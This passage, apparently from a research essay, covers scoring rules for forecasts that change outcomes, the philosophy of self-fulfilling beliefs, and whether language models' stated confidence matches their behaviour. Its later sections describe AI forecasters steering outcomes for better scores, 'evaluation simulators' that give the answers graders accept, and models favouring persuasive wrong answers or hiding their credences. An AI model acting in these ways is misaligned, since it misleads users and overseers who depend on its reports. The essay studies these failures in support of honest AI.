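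This guarantee makes the penalty for misreporting very uneven. With *L* = 0.3 and a permitted error of one percentage point, *K* must be 30. A small misreport then reduces the expected reward about 150 times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half, and about 26 billion times as much at 90% as at 10%. A model trained on this reward would learn almost nothing about unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such a guarantee has this defect, even for probabilities between a quarter and three quarters, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

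With three or more outcomes, the remedy fails because no proper score can keep the error below a certain size for every possible influence of a given strength. When the influence is weak, this minimum error is proportional to its strength, so a forecaster with little influence still makes only small errors.

A further difficulty arises when there are several fixed points. In another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the chance of a bank run is

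*f*(*q*) = *q* − 1.5(*q* − 0.1)(*q* − 0.6)(*q* − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Depositors who read "10%" mostly stay calm, while those who read "90%" mostly rush to withdraw. Under the Brier reward the best report is 100%, which makes the actual chance about 95%. The exponential score would bring the report close to a fixed point, but it would favour 90%, the highest. Reversing the sign of the exponent would make it favour 10%. Accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the calm outcome, so the designer's choice of score could decide whether the bank survives.

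### Which training procedures lead to a fixed point

Whether a trained model steers outcomes depends on how its developer trains it. The slope of the expected reward has two parts, and some training procedures follow only the first.

In supervised training, a developer can record each forecast and its outcome, then adjust the model to fit the records. Each recorded outcome is a fixed 1 or 0, so the calculation ignores the possibility that a different forecast would have changed it. For the Brier reward, the average update is 2[*f*(*q*) − *q*], where *f*(*q*) is the probability of the event when the forecast is *q*. The update is zero only at a fixed point, where *f*(*q*) = *q*. In *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson call this a stop gradient, after the programming command that makes a calculation treat a quantity as constant.

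Retraining in rounds has the same effect. If the model starts at 0.85 in the first bank example, runs happen 74.5% of the time, so the developer retrains it to forecast 0.745. The next rounds give about 0.714 and 0.704, approaching 0.7. The forecasts converge whenever raising the forecast by one percentage point moves the outcome by less than a point. In the example with three fixed points, the result depends on where training starts, so a model that starts at 50% drifts down to 10%, while one that starts at 70% drifts up to 90%. The procedure doesn't select for either fixed point, which Oesterheld and colleagues consider safer than a model that picks the fixed point with the best score.

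They also show that a prediction market settles near a fixed point if each trader has little weight, because no trader can gain much by moving the outcome. Learning methods that minimise regret also settle near a fixed point, provided regret means the score lost compared with the best forecast of the outcomes that actually occurred.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, usually takes the forecast's influence on the outcome into account. If the developer publishes each sampled forecast and waits for the outcome, the reward includes that influence. Reports near 0.85 receive a higher reward on average than reports near 0.70, so training moves the model towards 0.85. Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each possible report and picks the report with the highest estimate, also arrives at 0.85.

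By this test, if forecasts affected the outcomes, the method in *Rewarding Doubt* would reach the report that maximises the score. *ConfTuner*, which computes the gradient of the Brier penalty with the outcome held fixed, would reach a fixed point. The difference does not matter in their experiments, because the answers were already written. It also would not have mattered when Ye and colleagues trained a model on Polymarket questions, because the events were already over.

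That does not rule out steering after training. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways it could arise without any deliberate attempt to train it:

- A model may search over possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score, either by design or because it learned to.
- Developers or markets may keep the models with the best scores and drop the others, which favours models that influence outcomes.
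- A model trained only on past events may carry the aim of scoring well into a setting where it knows its forecasts have effects.
- Developers may build powerful models by some method other than gradient updates.

Selection can undo the protection of supervised training. If a developer tries several training set-ups on live forecasts and keeps the one with the highest total score, that choice rewards influence over outcomes even when no individual update does.

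### Auditing the forecaster

Another approach is to punish misreporting directly. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies a forecaster who faces an audit as well as a score. The audit is more likely to catch a misreport the further it is from the event's original probability. Chan considers two ways a forecast can influence that probability. In "drift", the probability moves towards the forecast, as in the first bank example. In "reversion", an extreme forecast moves the probability towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home.

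Chan proves that even when an audit is added to a strictly proper score, some misreport always earns more than the truth, however severe the penalty, unless the original probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. A heavier penalty does bring the best report closer to the truth. In the first bank example, an audit with an expected penalty of (*q* − 0.7)² lowers the best report from 85% to about 74%.

Without the score, the audit makes truth-telling optimal. A forecaster who receives a fixed payment minus the expected penalty from the audit can gain only by reducing that penalty, which is lowest for a truthful report. For a human expert, this is like a salary with a penalty for misconduct. Chan doubts that the arrangement carries over to software and acknowledges that the audit requires some knowledge of the true probability. That requirement is a nearly decisive objection to using the audit in training,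 because a developer who could compute how far a model's report is from the true probability would have little need for the model's forecast.

Chan also differs from Oesterheld and colleagues in defining the truth as the probability before the forecast. Under reversion, that probability is usually not a fixed point. If a candidate starts with a 90% chance, publishing "90%" lowers the chance to about 64% under Chan's formula. A forecaster who satisfied the auditor would therefore give readers a number that was badly wrong by election day.

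### Forecasts that depend on the response

If a forecast affects an event only through what people do in response, the forecaster can give a separate probability for each response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with an epidemic. Suppose a large outbreak is certain without social distancing and impossible with it, and officials order distancing whenever the forecast chance of an outbreak is above 50%. A forecast above 50% is then wrong because no outbreak follows, and a forecast of 50% or less is wrong because one does. But the pair "100% without distancing, 0% with it" is accurate whatever the officials decide.

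This requires that the listed responses capture every route by which the forecast affects the outcome, and that no hidden factor influences both the response and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that if one knows only which variables can affect which others, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if these conditions hold. The list must also be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks how much she would enjoy lunch at each of several restaurants. If the list does not include the dishes, a forecaster can still influence what she orders, for instance by predicting that she will not enjoy the meal, which leads her to choose something cheap.

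Even with a suitable list, ordinary scores don't make truth-telling optimal. In the two-project example, the forecaster gave conditional forecasts and still gained by lying about project A. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that if the designer knows nothing about how forecasts lead to responses, essentially no ordinary score is proper, even when only the forecast for the response that occurs has to be correct. Some decision maker could always react to accurate forecasts by choosing the less predictable option, and the forecaster would then do better by misreporting.

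They offer two ways around this. The first applies when the decision maker picks the option with the highest expected value according to the forecast. The forecaster's reward is the value the decision maker actually obtains, plus a small proper score for the forecast about the chosen option. The value gives the forecaster a reason to want the best option chosen, and the score makes it strictly best to report an accurate probability for that option. The designer must be able to put a number on every outcome and must know a lower limit for the difference in expected value between two options, because the score must never be worth more than that difference. The forecaster also has no strict incentive to be accurate about options that nobody chooses.

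The other way is to remove the uncertainty term from the score. In the first bank example the inaccuracy alone is [*q* − *f*(*q*)]², or 0.49(*q* − 0.7)², so a forecaster penalised only for inaccuracy would report 0.7. A single outcome cannot reveal this quantity, but several outcomes under the same forecast can. If the event happens in a share *m* of *n* cases, the estimate

(*m* − *q*)² − *m*(1 − *m*)/(*n* − 1)

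equals the squared inaccuracy on average, for any *n* of at least two. The estimate can be very noisy when *n* is small, but noise does not change which report has the best expected score.

This is the more attractive of the two for training because the designer doesn't need to know anyone's values or how the forecast affects the outcome. It requires only that a correct forecast exists and that the event repeats under the same conditions. A traffic forecast that thousands of drivers read every morning nearly meets these requirements, but a forecast about the collapse of a particular bank does not, because the bank can collapse only once. Every fixed point also has zero inaccuracy, so the score would not determine whether a model settles on a 10% or a 90% chance of a bank run.

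### Scoring several forecasters against each other

Hudson removes the incentive to influence decisions by having at least two forecasters compete. Each receives its own proper score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always sum to zero. Choosing a more predictable project then raises everyone's proper score equally, so no forecaster gains from steering the decision toward one.

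Suppose two forecasters assess the projects from the earlier example, and the company believes the more optimistic forecaster about each project. If one reports 20% for project A and the other truthfully reports 50%, the company still starts A. The truthful forecaster's expected Brier score is −0.25 and the other's is −0.34. Subtracting the other forecaster's score from each gives the truthful one 0.09 and the liar −0.09. Lying loses points and no longer changes the decision. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the company picks the best project and all the forecasters are truthful about that project. Among scores that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so Hudson concludes that such honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

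When two forecasters disagree, a company that believes the more optimistic one ignores half of the advice. The company can average the forecasts instead, but with three or more forecasters the guarantee then holds only if groups of them can coordinate their reports. None of these rules strictly rewards truthful forecasts about the projects the company rejects. Choosing a project on which the forecasters disagree, whenever there is one, would reward truthful forecasts about every project, but a tiny error in one forecast could then lead the company to choose a bad project.

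The most demanding assumption is that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Hudson's proofs do not cover forecasters with different information, but people usually consult more than one forecaster because their information differs. Two copies of the same model would come closer to meeting the assumption than two human experts.

Hudson tested the method with small neural networks in an artificial problem with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let the networks learn from their influence on the decision maker. Networks trained alone became the most accurate about the chosen actions. Their accuracy over all actions improved early but then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, both kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it. Comparing two slightly different forecasts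 from the same network reduced steering faster than training on outcomes the network could not affect. These results suggest that the method can work even when forecasters disagree somewhat, but the problem was far simpler than real decisions.

The same cancellation can occur in GRPO. Suppose a developer samples eight forecasts of a bank run, publishes one at random and scores all eight against the outcome. The published forecast's influence changes the scores of the whole group, so subtracting the group's average score removes the incentive to make the run more predictable, and training settles at the fixed point of 0.7. If the developer instead publishes each forecast to a separate audience with its own outcome, the incentive remains and training moves towards 0.85. This calculation assumes that the developer leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

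## What should an agent believe when its belief changes the facts?

In the bank-run example, the forecaster can publish one probability and believe another, because depositors react only to the published one. An athlete who jumps further when she feels confident can't do this, because her belief itself changes her chances. In 2013, the philosophers Hilary Greaves, Michael Caie and Selim Berker each used such cases to challenge theories that judge beliefs by how well they serve the truth.

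### Judging beliefs by their accuracy

Epistemic decision theory treats credences as options and ranks them by accuracy, much as ordinary decision theory ranks actions by their benefits. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* also lists the names "epistemic utility theory" and "accuracy-first epistemology".) Its supporters use it to explain why credences should obey the laws of probability and to defend conditionalization, the rule that after learning *E*, a person's credence in a claim should equal her earlier credence in it given *E*.

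To compare her own credences *c* with some alternative *c*′, an agent works out the expected accuracy of *c*′:

Σ *c*(*w*) · *A*(*c*′, *w*).

The sum runs over possible worlds *w*, and *A*(*c*′, *w*) is how accurate *c*′ is in that world. If *c* obeys the laws of probability and *A* is a strictly proper score, such as the Brier score, the sum is highest when *c*′ equals *c*. An agent with such credences therefore expects them to be more accurate than any others.

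Philosophers want this property because without it, a credence would undermine itself. Under the linear score, for instance, someone with a credence of 70% would have a reason to become certain without learning anything. Carr reports in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* that James Joyce, who gave an influential accuracy argument in 1998, compares this to believing "it is raining, but I don't believe it is raining".

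The formula holds the probability of each world, *c*(*w*), fixed while the agent considers different credences. This assumption is reasonable for tomorrow's weather, but it fails in Greaves's examples.

### Imps and Leap

In the Imps case, Emily walks through a garden and sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is *y*, each of the ten comes out to play with a chance of 1 − *y*/2. If she is certain that the child is there, each has a 50% chance of coming out. If she is certain that no child is there, all ten will come out.

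Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, calculate how inaccurate Emily should expect to be. They add up the Brier penalties for the eleven children, assuming that her credence about each child in the summerhouse matches the chance:

(1 − *y*)² + 10 · (1 − *y*/2)(*y*/2) = 1 + 3*y* − 1.5*y*².

| Credence in the visible child | Chance for each other child | Expected inaccuracy |
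|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 2.13 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.50 |

Emily is most accurate if she denies what she can plainly see. She is then completely wrong about one child but exactly right about the other ten, whereas if she believes her eyes, she is half a unit from the truth about each of the ten. Philosophers call this an epistemic bribe. Denial adds one point to her total penalty, while belief adds a quarter of a point for each of the other children, so denial would not improve her accuracy if there were fewer than four of them.

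In the Leap case, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Every credence is therefore a fixed point. If he adopts a credence of *y*, his expected inaccuracy is

*y*(1 − *y*)² + (1 − *y*)*y*² = *y*(1 − *y*),

which is zero at 0 and at 1 and highest in the middle. The last column of the table applies the original formula instead, for a Bob whose credence is now 50%. It keeps the chance at 50% whatever credence he considers.

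| Credence considered | Expected inaccuracy if Bob adopts it | Expected inaccuracy with the chance held at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

If Bob takes the effects of his belief into account, certainty of success and certainty of failure are equally good, and both are better than doubt. If he ignores those effects, he will judge whatever credence he already has to be the best one, whether it is 50% or any other number.

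### Evidential and causal expected accuracy

Decision theorists have two standard ways to account for the connection between an option and the facts, and both also apply to credences. Evidential expected accuracy replaces *c*(*w*) with the probability of *w* given that the agent adopts *c*′. Causal expected accuracy replaces it with the probability *w* would have if the agent adopted *c*′.

In Imps and Leap, the agent's credence causally affects the facts, and adopting a credence is also evidence of its effects, so the two versions agree. Under both, Emily should deny that there is a child in front of her, and Bob should be certain either that he will make the leap or that he won't.

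The evidential and causal versions disagree when a belief is evidence about the facts but does not affect them. Suppose that the summerhouse children made up their minds an hour ago, using a near-perfect prediction of what Emily would believe. Denying that the visible child is there would still be excellent evidence that the other ten are coming, so the evidential version still favours the denial. The causal version does not, because nothing Emily believes now can affect what the children decided, and the denial would only make her wrong about one more child. The causal version therefore avoids the bribe in this case, but not in Greaves's original case, where Emily's belief affects whether the children come.

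Adopting either version also means giving up the idea that, under a strictly proper score, an agent with any coherent credence will expect that credence to score best. In Leap, if Bob's credence were 50%, he would rate 0 and 1 as better than his own credence, even under the Brier score. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, argue that this idea cannot be part of epistemic decision theory as they understand it, and that philosophers have confused two different projects.

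### Does the bribe really pay?

Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, dispute Greaves's sum because it counts only eleven propositions. Emily's credences also commit her to views on combinations of them, such as "the visible child and the first summerhouse child are either both outside or both not". If she believes her eyes, her credence in that claim is 50%, which matches its chance. If she takes the bribe, her credence is 0 even though the claim is certainly true.

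Each of the eleven children may be outside or not, which gives 2,048 complete possibilities, and every set of these possibilities is a proposition. Joyce and Weatherson score Emily on all of the propositions. Taking the bribe makes her certain of one false possibility, so she is completely wrong about half of the propositions and right about the rest. Her average inaccuracy is then 0.5, the worst a coherent believer can get. If she believes what she sees, her average inaccuracy is just under 0.25.

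They have a more ordinary reason to count combinations. Suppose one forecaster expects a single storm and gives a 75% chance of rain on Wednesday and 25% on Thursday, while another gives 0% for every day. The storm comes on Thursday. Adding up the squared errors for each day gives the first forecaster a penalty of 1.125 and the second a penalty of 1, although only the first predicted a storm.

Their argument rules out certainty in a specific falsehood as the price of a bribe, but it leaves smaller bribes alone. Joyce and Weatherson give the example of someone who can make a second proposition certain by raising a well-founded credence from 90% to 91%, and they offer no full answer to it. A smaller bribe also exists within Imps. If Emily treats the children as independent, her average inaccuracy over all the propositions is

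¼ · [1 + *s*¹⁰(2*y*² − 4*y* + 1)], where *s* = 1 − *y* + *y*²/2.

This is lowest when *y* is about 0.4, at 0.2485, compared with 0.2498 when she believes what she sees. The gain is tiny, but an Emily who cared only about accuracy would still doubt that the child in plain view was there.

### Fitting the world or changing it

Konek and Levinstein accept that denial can produce more accuracy but argue that this does not make it rational. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in her record. Beliefs are like the detective's record in that they are good when they fit the world as it is. A detective who secretly swapped the margarine for butter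 would make her record accurate, but she would deserve no credit for it as an observer.

On this view, adopting a credence is an act, and if Emily cares only about accuracy, her best act is to deny that the child is there. But Konek and Levinstein regard this as a practical matter, like deciding whether to build the Large Hadron Collider or read one's sister's diary. Those acts could also make someone's beliefs more accurate, yet it isn't epistemically irrational to decline to do them. Whether Emily's credences are rational depends instead on whether she ought to consider some other set of credences more accurate, given the world as it now is.

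If Emily has taken the bribe, she ought to. She has conclusive evidence that the visible child is there, and she knows that the other ten will come out. Given these facts, certainty that all eleven will be outside would have an inaccuracy of 0, while her own credences have an inaccuracy of 1. Switching would not help her, because believing in the visible child would cut the others' chances to 50% and raise her expected inaccuracy to 5. Konek and Levinstein consider this irrelevant, since a theory of rational belief identifies defective credences but leaves open what to do about them. Emily has no better alternative only if she is certain that the visible child is there and gives each of the others a 50% chance of coming out.

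This verdict requires more than a strictly proper score. If Emily has fully convinced herself that the visible child isn't there, she assigns the child a probability of 0, so by her own calculation her credences are perfect. Konek and Levinstein therefore add a principle, Deference to Chance, under which she must estimate accuracy from the chances she knows, even where her credences differ from them. They admit that the principle is not fully general, because a bribe could reward Emily for being wrong about the chances themselves. In this case, the argument against denial depends largely on the added principle, and not only on the persuasive idea that beliefs should fit the world.

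Their verdict on Leap is far more permissive, allowing any credence from certainty of failure to certainty of success as rational. Bob's chance of success matches whatever credence he has, so he has no reason to consider another credence more accurate.

### Would the believer still endorse it?

Joyce's own reply, in a chapter of Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn's *Epistemic Consequentialism* (2018), appeals to ratification. The term comes from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, who introduced it as an equilibrium concept for individual choice, according to Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990). Roughly, a decision is ratifiable if it still looks best assuming one has made it. Applied to belief, the test is whether a credence is still the best one assuming the agent holds it.

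Suppose Emily considers denial before committing herself. If she assumes that she will deny the visible child, she still expects that child to be there and the other ten to come out, so certainty about all eleven looks better to her than denial, and denial fails the test. If she assumes that she will believe her eyes, each of the other ten has a 50% chance of coming out. She would hold credences that match those chances, so they pass. This version of the test rules out denial without the principle of Deference to Chance because it uses what Emily thinks before she denies the child. If it used her credences afterwards, denial would pass, because she would then expect those credences to be the most accurate.

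With the Brier score, the ratifiable credences are the fixed points, meaning those that equal the chance they produce. In Leap, every credence is ratifiable. In Promotion, another of Greaves's cases, an insecure boss prefers employees who lack confidence, so if Alice has credence *y* that she will be promoted, her chance of promotion is 1 − *y*. Only a credence of 50% is ratifiable, and in this case it also has the lowest expected inaccuracy. Konek and Levinstein's test gives the same results for both cases.

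Both tests can leave an agent with no rational option. Konek and Levinstein change Promotion so that Alice is certain to get the job if her credence is below 50% and certain not to otherwise. Whatever she believes, she ought to prefer a different credence. They accept this result and attribute it to the situation, which they compare to two buttons wired so that whichever one a person prefers pays less than the other.

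Carr discusses an earlier version of Joyce's reply, which separates choosing a credence from being in the resulting state. The reply builds on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected the player to leave a second, smaller prize behind. Under causal decision theory, she should take both, since the contents of the box are already fixed. But if someone offers her a pill before the prediction that will make her leave the smaller prize, it is rational to take the pill even though the choice it causes is irrational. Similarly, adopting a strange credence might be a good choice that leads to a bad state.

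Carr thinks this might work for Caie's cases, in which a belief makes itself false. Suppose a gymnast's handstand will succeed exactly when her credence in success is 50% or less. Her most accurate option is a credence of 50% in success and 0 in failure. These add up to only 50%, so the state breaks the laws of probability and we can criticize it separately from the choice. The separation doesn't help in Leap. If Bob goes from 50% to certainty without new evidence, his certainty is coherent and perfectly accurate. Its only fault is that he reached it without new evidence, which is what he should do if his aim is accuracy.

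### Is accuracy enough?

Carr draws a more radical conclusion from a case much like Leap. A reliable yoga teacher tells a student that her chance of doing a handstand will equal her credence that she will succeed. Her earlier credence in success, conditional on this information, was 50%, so conditionalization requires her to have a credence of 50% now. The evidential and causal versions both require her to move to 0% or 100%.

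Carr gives three reasons for thinking that the evidence permits 50%:

- The student might have good evidence, perhaps from brain scans, that she is the kind of person who will be uncertain in this situation.
- The teacher's information is symmetrical, since it favours neither success nor failure.
- It would be odd if the same evidence supported complete confidence in success and complete confidence in failure, but nothing in between.

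If this is right, believing what the evidence supports and trying to be as accurate as possible are different aims. The original formula avoids the conflict by ignoring the effects of belief, but Carr argues that it no longer measures the expected accuracy of anyone's beliefs, because it compares credences as mathematical objects, even in worlds where nobody holds them. The student knows that a credence of 1 would be perfectly accurate if she held it, but the formula gives it an expected inaccuracy of 0.50 because it also counts worlds in which she fails, where she could not have had that credence.

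Carr would keep conditionalization and the laws of probability and give up the claim that the pursuit of accuracy justifies them. The original formula agrees with these rules, but its defenders then have to explain why anyone should follow it. Carr does not discuss Imps, but the same choice arises there. If only accuracy mattered, Emily should deny that the child is there, so anyone who defends a rule about respecting evidence has to explain why she shouldn't.

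Konek and Levinstein respond with an analogy about buying a present. You could buy your partner socks and give her a pill that makes her want them, or you could find out what she wants and buy that. The pill may produce a better match between gift and desire, but only the second strategy produces it in the right way. They argue that rational norms are likewise a good way to achieve accuracy because they fit beliefs to the world.

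This answers the objection that the original formula has no sensible interpretation. It does not fully answer Carr, because "in the right way" is an extra requirement that does not follow from valuing accuracy, and a person who cared only about the match would use the pill.

### Which self-fulfilling credence should Bob choose?

Ratification and Konek and Levinstein's test both allow Bob any credence, so neither helps him choose one. He could pick the ratifiable credence with the lowest expected inaccuracy, but 0 and 1 tie for lowest, and this rule rewards him for changing the facts to suit his beliefs. His wish to survive is an excellent practical reason to be confident, but Carr excludes practical reasons when judging what the evidence supports.

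Conditionalization does give Bob a definite answer, based on his earlier beliefs. If he had good evidence that he tends to be confident before a jump, he may already have expected to succeed in such a situation, and he should then stay confident. Someone with a record of losing his nerve might reasonably reach a low credence in success from the same information about the chasm. The answer is only as good as the earlier credence, and Carr argues only that 50% is a reasonable starting credence.

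Even a unique fixed point, the only credence that matches the chance it produces, may not be what the agent should believe. Carr imagines a proposition whose chance ends up 50 percentage points above or below whatever credence one adopts, except that a credence of 79% makes the chance 79%. Both tests select 79%, but Carr denies that its being the only match is any reason to think the evidence supports it.

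A defender of the tests can reply that anyone who held a different credence, and knew it, would also know that the chance was far from that credence. Konek and Levinstein assume that agents always know their own credences. Carr doubts that rationality requires this, since someone could have good evidence from psychology that her introspection is unreliable. If she didn't know her own credence, she might hold one of 60% and be unable to tell that the chance was only 10%.

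## Does a calibrated number show what the model believes?

Someone with unreliable introspection can sincerely report 80% confidence while acting as if they were 60% confident. A language model's stated confidence could similarly differ from the confidence its behaviour implies. A proper scoring rule would not necessarily reveal the mismatch, because it compares the stated confidence only with the outcome.

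### Calibration and honesty

Confidence reports are calibrated when they match outcomes and honest when they match beliefs, so they can be one without the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a football referee who wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes, so he ignores their accurate signal and disallows a good goal. His call is false, but it is honest because he believes it. Similarly, a forecaster with misleading evidence can truthfully report how confident she is and still be badly calibrated.

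The opposite case is a bigger concern in training. In 2022, Stephanie Lin and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence. Keeling and Street cite their warning that a model could become calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 50% chance on the other half, but states 70% every time. It is calibrated, as is any model that always states its overall accuracy. But when it can ask for help, it asks only on the harder half, so its choices reflect a difference that its stated confidence leaves out. A proper score would give it a higher reward for the more informative reports of 90% on the easier half and 50% on the harder half.

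Suppose a second model states 90% and 50% correctly but never asks for help, even when a mistake would do great harm. Its Brier reward is already as high as its information allows, so further training on this reward would not make its behaviour match its reports. A proper score rewards the model for reporting the probability that the grader will mark its answer correct, given the information it uses in reporting. It does not require that number to match a credence that guides the rest of the model's behaviour.

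### When the grader makes mistakes

The grader's verdict can also differ from the truth. Suppose a grader passes right answers with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*. An answer with success probability *p* then passes with probability

*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*).

When a strictly proper score is based on a grader's verdict, the best confidence to state is the probability that the grader will mark the answer correct. Suppose the grader accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and an answer has a 50% chance of being right. The best confidence to state is then 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.575. A developer who measured calibration with the same grader would find no error, although answers given with 57.5% confidence are right only half the time.

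With these error rates, the best report is too high when *p* is below 80% and too low when *p* is above it. For an answer that is certain to be wrong, the best report is 20%. A developer who knew both rates could recover the true probability as (*q* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*), but the rates usually vary from answer to answer. For example, a human reader or a language model acting as the grader may mark a persuasive wrong answer as correct more often than a clumsy one.

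The reward can then favour an answer that is less likely to be right, as well as the wrong confidence number. Suppose a model can give a plain answer with a 50% chance of being right or a persuasive one with a 40% chance, and the grader would pass the persuasive one 60% of the time even if it were wrong. If *a* is still 0.95, the plain answer passes 57.5% of the time and the persuasive one 74%. Under RLCR, a model that truthfully reports its probability of passing gets an average reward equal to the square of that probability, which is 0.33 for the plain answer and 0.55 for the persuasive one.

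Friedl and colleagues prove a related result for agents that give a single answer without a probability. If an agent can learn to predict the grader's mistakes, then under some technical conditions every optimal agent gives the answer the grader would accept, even when it considers another answer more likely to be correct. They call such an agent an evaluation simulator. They add that unpredictable mistakes may preserve the incentive for honesty. Such mistakes do preserve it for a single answer if *a* and *b* are the same for every answer and *a* is larger, because the answer most likely to be correct still has the best chance of passing. But even purely random mistakes distort a stated probability, as the shift from 50% to 57.5% shows.

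### Questions the grader cannot check

The paper's main theorem concerns a grader that makes no mistakes during training. It addresses the problem of how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, even about facts its developers cannot observe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge whether code is correct. A human engineer labels every training example correctly, but would miss some subtler faults that do not appear in training. One model might learn to predict whether code is correct, and another to predict what the engineer would conclude. Both earn full reward on every training example, so the reward cannot favour either. They give different answers only on code that the engineer would misjudge.

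The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the reward follows the grader's best guess, that the grader is always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation, and that the training method does not favour one agent over another if both perform optimally in training. Under these assumptions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The theorem does not establish how often this would happen. Real training methods reach some solutions more easily than others, which could favour either honesty or simulation. The theorem also covers only feedback based on behaviour, so it does not rule out methods that examine a model's internal activity. Most of the remaining assumptions make the developers' task easier. For example, the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, and the agent is never mistaken about what it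 observes.

Friedl and colleagues distinguish their problem from scoring credences in two ways. First, a proper score applies to a whole probability distribution, whereas an honest agent in their sense asserts the one value it thinks most likely. Second, a scoring rule gives a forecaster with fixed aims a reason to be truthful when it expects a reward, but training has to shape the aims themselves so that the agent stays honest after the rewards stop.

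The first difference limits what the theorem formally covers, but its argument also applies to probabilities. If the grader is always right, a model earns the same Brier reward for stating its chance of being correct as for stating its chance of being marked correct. The second difference applies directly to a deployed language model, which normally receives no reward for its answers to users.

### Do models act on the numbers they state?

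One way to look for a hidden credence is to compare a model's stated probabilities with its choices. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's choices reveal anything about the outcome that its stated probability doesn't. For example, a model might give many patients a 30% chance of heart disease. If the ones it diagnoses with the disease turn out to have it more often than the others, its choices contain information that the 30% left out.

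The researchers used four diagnosis tasks. Two used real records on heart disease and diabetes, and two used a paediatric expert's statistical models of fever and crying in children. Each language model received 200 cases per task, with five repetitions. The researchers asked for a probability and a decision in separate conversations, so that neither answer could influence the other. For the decision, the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The table shows how much adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis. If the probability already captured all the relevant information in the decision, the reduction would be about zero.

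| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 30.1% | 15.2% |

A separate statistical test found leftover information in all 16 combinations of model and task. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove it, which is good evidence that calibration and this kind of faithfulness are different properties. Yamin and colleagues describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models, which is fair on average but less so for heart disease.

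Some of the leftover information may come from something other than a hidden belief. If a model's stated probability varies randomly from one conversation to the next, a separate decision will add information because it is a second measurement. The test also assumes the model's preferences depend only on the action and the diagnosis. A model that was more cautious with older patients for reasons unrelated to disease risk could fail the test, because age also predicts disease.

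Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions shift consistently as the stated probability rises. The decisions clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations. In six, the evidence was compatible with no shift at some point in the range, and in one, Llama on fever, the decisions moved the wrong way. The researchers prove that a model passes both tests exactly when its behaviour matches that of some roughly rational agent who really holds the stated probabilities. A sufficiently capable deceiver could also match that behaviour, so they take a pass to mean only that the tests have not disproved the model's report of its beliefs.

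In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a mismatch in the other direction: models' stated confidence contained useful information that the models didn't use when deciding whether to answer. The researchers told ten models that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer and let them abstain. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. At penalties of 10 or more, their decisions agreed with their stated confidence between 12% and 62% of the time. When the researchers applied the best threshold to GPT-5-mini's stated confidence to decide when it should answer, its score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09.

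Other evidence suggests that models do use some form of confidence when they decide whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, measured four models' confidence on multiple-choice questions, then asked the questions again with an option to abstain. Stated confidence helped predict abstention in every model, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities of the answer tokens. Adding a pattern of internal activity associated with high confidence made Gemma 3 27B abstain less, and adding the opposite pattern made it abstain more.

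This is stronger evidence than a correlation, though the pattern may partly represent the choice to abstain, because the researchers built it by contrasting questions where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with questions where the gap was small. The results don't necessarily conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, since a model can abstain when it is unsure without being able to work out that, with a 10-point penalty, it should answer only if it is at least about 91% confident. When Kumaran and colleagues stated the threshold directly, the models used their confidence to apply it.

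### Does training change the report or the belief?

If confidence training only taught a model to turn an existing internal signal into a better-calibrated number, the model's stated confidence would change while the signal stayed much the same. Researchers look for such signals by training probes on a model's internal activity.

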